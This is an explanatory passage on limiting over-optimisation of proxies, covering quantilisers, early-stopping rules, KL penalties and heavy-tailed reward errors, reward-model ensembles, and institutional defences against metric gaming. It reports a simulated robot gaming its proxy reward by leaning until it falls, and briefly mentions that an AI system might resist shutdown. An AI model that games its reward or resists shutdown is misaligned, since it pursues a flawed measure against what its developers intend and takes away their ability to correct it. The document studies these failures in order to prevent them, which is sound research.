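When optimisation first helps and then harms, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak, but finding the peak normally requires measuring the goal. Karwowski and colleagues proposed a rule that needs less information. The designer only has to know that the direction in which the goal rises fastest is within some angle θ (theta) of the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. The rule has three steps:

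1. Follow the path that raises the proxy fastest.
2. Whenever the path turns at a limit, measure the angle between its new direction and the proxy's own direction.
3. Stop when that angle exceeds 90° − θ.

Up to that point, the path is less than 90 degrees from every direction the goal could have, so following it increases every possible goal. Going further would reduce at least one of them.

In the budget example, where the goal is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, θ is 37 degrees, so the rule stops when the path is more than 53 degrees from the proxy's direction. When the budget runs out, the path turns to 72 degrees from that direction, so the rule stops there, at a goal value of 7. Fully optimising the proxy would have reduced the goal value to 5.

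The same caution can also stop optimization too early. With the proxy 1.1a + b, θ is only 16 degrees, but the path turns to 87 degrees when the budget runs out. The rule stops at a goal value of about 7.6, although continuing would have raised it to 10. The rule treats the two cases alike because it has no information about which side of the proxy the goal lies on.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the small decision problems they had used to measure how often the true reward drops. The rule prevented the drop every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss was smaller when the proxy was closer to the goal.

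The guarantee depends on θ being large enough. If the designer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Expert judgements of the goal could help to estimate θ. The rule also requires knowing how often the system takes each action in each situation, which is hard to estimate for large systems.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit on optimisation, the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the method for a system that learns from human demonstrations:

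1. Collect options that people would ordinarily choose.
2. Rank them by the proxy.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q.

A quantiliser chooses any given option at most 1/q times as often as people do. If hidden harm can't be negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times theirs.

Suppose one in a million of the plans that human traders follow causes a crash that costs £1 billion. The average harm is then £1,000 per plan. With q at 1%, the quantiliser follows such a plan at most one time in 10,000, so its average harm is at most £100,000. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a system that maximises profit will cause one every time.

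A smaller q brings higher proxy scores but weakens the limit on harm. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden harm is 0.01 on the same scale. The guaranteed goal value is the average proxy score minus the largest possible average harm:

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest average harm | Guaranteed goal value |
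|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only the average harm of ordinary options, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with the right q. A strategy that sometimes takes actions people never take has no guarantee, because that average doesn't limit how harmful those actions could be.

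Best-of-n sampling limits expected harm in a similar way. The chance that an answer appears among n samples is at most n times its ordinary chance, so keeping the best of 100 answers multiplies expected harm by at most 100. This bound applies to a single choice, but if a system makes ten choices in a row and each can be ten times as likely as usual, the whole sequence can be ten billion times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but requires examples of whole plans.

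### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the proxy can overstate an option's value but never understate it. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of the ordinary options have a hidden harm of 10 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless, but the top 1% by proxy could consist entirely of harmful options.

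If hidden benefits can't exceed some amount c, a guarantee remains but is lower by c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c when q is 1%. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating people's ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers did better on the true reward than the maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only with q at 1%. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation.

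One of those two was pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply good average results, and Carey's quantilisers only approximated the ideal ones. We can learn little from these small experiments about how to build a quantiliser from a large language model. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training quantilisers an open problem.

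### Penalising distance from a starting point

In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence. If P(x) is the new model's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the original model's, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the original model gives each of two answers half the time and the new one gives them 90% and 10% of the time, it is about 0.37. Training then maximises

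average proxy score − w × KL(P‖Q)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the model's answers similar to those on which the reward model was accurate.

Whether a KL penalty works depends on how heavy the tails of the proxy's error are. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

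The proof constructs such a model by making very rare, very high-scoring answers slightly less rare. Suppose the proxy scores of the original answers are at least 1, and exceed x with probability x^−2.5. Choose a threshold t, and raise the chance of a score above t to 10/t:

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.83 |
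| 1,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1% | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million billion | 0.001% | 0.0002 |

The average score rises by 16 to 17 points in every row. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, such a rise would require a KL divergence of at least 60. In the last row, 99.999% of the model's answers come from the same range as before, so their average quality has hardly changed despite the much higher average score.

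The quantiliser's limit is stricter because it applies to each answer separately. In the second row, a KL divergence of only 0.12 allows the model to make some answers about 316,000 times as likely as before.

### How likely the KL penalty is to fail

These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the ordinary penalty is more likely to lead to a model with a high score and a large divergence, and that this model may also have a high goal value. They consider failure likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level. Within that limit, the model can either improve its ordinary answers or produce rare answers with extreme errors, and the second raises the score more.

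Developers could prevent this kind of failure by capping the reward, but a cap also distorts the reward. If a trading system's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it gives the system no incentive to keep a loss at that limit rather than let it grow ten times as large.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign of the problem in the reward models they tested. They searched for answers with unusually high scores, but giving the best one they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search didn't cover every possible answer, so answers with even higher scores could exist.

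Light tails don't explain why over-optimisation happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. In their example, goal values follow a bell curve, and only options with goal values between −1 and 1 have any error. The error also follows a bell curve, with an average of zero and twice the spread of the goal values. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling options, so even the strongest selection can't raise the average goal value above about 1.

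### Why a little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts with the policies that would be best if it knew nothing about its environment or what people want. It then shifts towards those with higher proxy scores by multiplying each policy's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λM), where M is the proxy score and λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent chooses among the starting policies at random.

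According to the theorem, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, gives a better average result than the starting policies. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

The reason is that when λ is small, the goal's average changes by approximately λ times the covariance of proxy and goal. A crude proxy therefore helps at first if it has any positive correlation with the goal among the starting policies. Suppose there are 100 of these policies:

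- 50 have a proxy score of 0 and a goal value of 0.4.
- 49 have a proxy score of 1 and a goal value of 0.6.
- One has a proxy score of 1.5 and a goal value of 0, which is a catastrophe.

Increasing the pressure gives these averages:

| Pressure λ | Average goal value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.001 |

The theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure or how large the benefit will be. In this example, the best possible gain is about 0.06, while too much pressure can cause a loss of almost 0.5. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting a system's capability limits how useful it can be.

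### Changing the proxy along the way

A designer can keep changing what the system optimises instead of limiting optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a rule for this, which Neth examines. The rule uses the sensitivity of each component, which is how much the goal gains from one more unit of resources spent on that component. At each stage, the designer gives the optimiser a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive components and holds the others constant. The optimiser then moves resources from the components where they add least to the goal to those where they add most.

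Suppose four components are worth 2, 4, 4 and 8, the goal is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Adding a unit to the largest component uses up the most of this limit, so the component at 8 is the least sensitive and the one at 2 the most. Raising the smallest from 2 to 4 lowers the largest from 8 to about 7.2, and the goal rises from 18 to 19.2. If the designer keeps updating the choice of components as the sensitivities change, all four end at 5, and the goal reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the rule leads to the best feasible state if their compactness condition holds.

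Neth objects that designers use a proxy because they lack certain measurements, and the rule requires those same measurements. To find the most and least sensitive components, the designer must be able to measure every component and know how each one affects the goal. Keeping the others constant also requires measuring them. A designer who could do all this could often pursue the goal directly. The rule could still save money if the designer can afford to measure everything occasionally but not continuously. It doesn't help with a component that nobody can measure.

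### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a weaker rule. The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops if results on the actual goal start to get worse, looks for a better proxy and begins again. The designer needs to know only whether those results are getting better or worse, not by how much or why.

It guarantees correspondingly less, since it may never reach the best state and the goal may fall from the first step. But it can work well when the goal rises at first. In Neth's earlier example, where the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and x and y both start at 3, stopping at the peak gives a goal value of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64.

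Delay can remove this advantage. If the designer learns of the fall only after x has increased by another half unit, the goal is already about 5.7, below its starting value of 6. Harm from neglect often appears late, as it did at the English hospital that postponed follow-up eye appointments.

Outside events also make it hard to tell whether the proxy is failing. A school's results might fall because poorer families moved into the area, even though its new policy was helping, or rise for unrelated reasons while the policy did harm. Comparing the school with similar schools that didn't adopt the policy would help separate the policy's effect from that of outside events.

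Someone must also be able to stop pursuing the proxy when it fails. Neth mentions that laws or institutions may require officials to keep pursuing a failing metric, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth still thinks making AI systems accept shutdown is probably easier than building a proxy that is right in every state of the world.

### Using several proxies at once

A designer can also require good results on several proxies. In AI training, developers can train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Coste and colleagues, whose 2023 work Neth cites, found that such ensembles help reduce over-optimisation.

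An ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is one in 100,000, so using the lowest of the five scores almost always avoids the error. If they all learned the error from the same human raters, the chance that all five overrate it is still 10%.

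The same applies to averages. In the example of the 100 applicants, the winner's ability averaged 1.77 when one examiner marked the papers. Averaging the marks of four examiners with independent errors would raise this to 2.24. If half of the variance in each examiner's error came from something that affected all of them, such as a badly chosen question, four examiners would raise it only to 1.97, and adding more examiners could not raise it above 2.05.

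Neth points out that even a large set of proxies can miss a component of the goal. Adding a different kind of evidence therefore probably helps more than adding another reward model of the same kind.

### Building expected errors into the objective

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong suggested that designers could use their knowledge of Goodhart's law itself. A system might know the proxy M but be uncertain about the error ξ, where the true goal is M − ξ. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average, and the system does best by maximising M.

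But people who worry about Goodhart's law don't consider the two equally likely. They expect that maximising the proxy would be worse for the goal than some default policy. This belief rules out some errors. Suppose there are three plans and two equally likely sets of errors:

| Plan | Proxy | Errors in case 1 | Goal in case 1 | Errors in case 2 | Goal in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
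| Moderate | 5 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
| Maximum | 10 | 15 | −5 | −15 | 25 |

If both cases are possible, the maximum plan has the highest expected goal value, 10. But if we believe that maximising the proxy is worse than the default, we must rule out case 2, and the moderate plan is then best, with a goal value of 3.

One commenter objected that this knowledge achieves little unless the errors have some known structure. Suppose a fourth plan has a proxy score of 9.9 and an error unrelated to the maximum plan's. Ruling out case 2 leaves that plan's expected error at zero, so the system chooses it, replacing one extreme plan with another. The commenter suggested extending the belief to every plan with too high a proxy score, but wondered whether this would just be a complicated way of telling the system to settle for a good enough score.

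Armstrong replied that people probably know quite a bit more about the errors than this. The proposal is best understood as a way to use such knowledge, since the designer's beliefs about the errors determine how cautious the system is. Those beliefs can be wrong, and if they rule out the true error, the system can confidently choose a bad plan.

### Making a measure harder to game

Institutions have a further problem, because the people they measure can study the rule and adapt to it. Manheim discusses four main tools for this and the drawbacks of each:

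| Tool | What it does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | Less trust, and people eventually work out or leak the measure |
| Randomisation | People can't be sure which measures will count | Rewards seem arbitrary and match the goal less closely |
| Diversification | Neglecting one part of the goal no longer costs nothing | More measures to pay for, understand and protect from gaming |
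| Judging after the event | Judges can discount results that people have gamed | Late feedback, and power that the judges may abuse |

Keeping a measure secret works best when people understand the goal but not the exact measure. Schools do this when they set new exam questions every year, although pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage. Secrecy works less well if the officials who know the measure also benefit from good results, since they have a reason to reveal it.

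Diversifying the measures helps when a proxy omits part of the goal. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of the missing subjects, such as hours spent on art, can reduce the pressure to cut them. But extra tests take up teaching time, and they don't help if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way.

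Randomisation can provide some of this coverage with fewer tests. Suppose an inspectorate can test only two of ten subjects. If it announces them in advance, schools can neglect the other eight. But if it draws them by lot after the school year, each subject has a one-in-five chance of counting, so a school that wants a high expected score has to teach all ten. Randomisation doesn't improve the tests, and a school that drills pupils in test technique will still gain from it whichever subjects are drawn.

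An institution that judges after the event can reduce suspicion by fixing most of the rule beforehand, for example by announcing the possible measures and deciding their weights later. Manheim suggests leaving that decision to someone with no direct stake, or announcing in advance how a random draw will set the weights. He supports these tools with reasoning and examples rather than comparative trials, so it is uncertain how much each one reduces gaming.

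Institutions can also put less weight on the measure. A bonus for reaching a set level of sales gives staff less reason to pester customers than a commission on every sale does. But people may stop trying once they reach that level, and a limit can become a target. After regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

If rewarding people based on any available measure would do more harm than good, Manheim recommends using measurement only to find problems. A manager could use performance figures to decide who needs help and who could mentor them, instead of who gets a bonus. Keeping a measure in that role can be hard. The phonics check in British schools began as a way to identify pupils who might struggle to read, but soon became a way to judge their teachers and schools.
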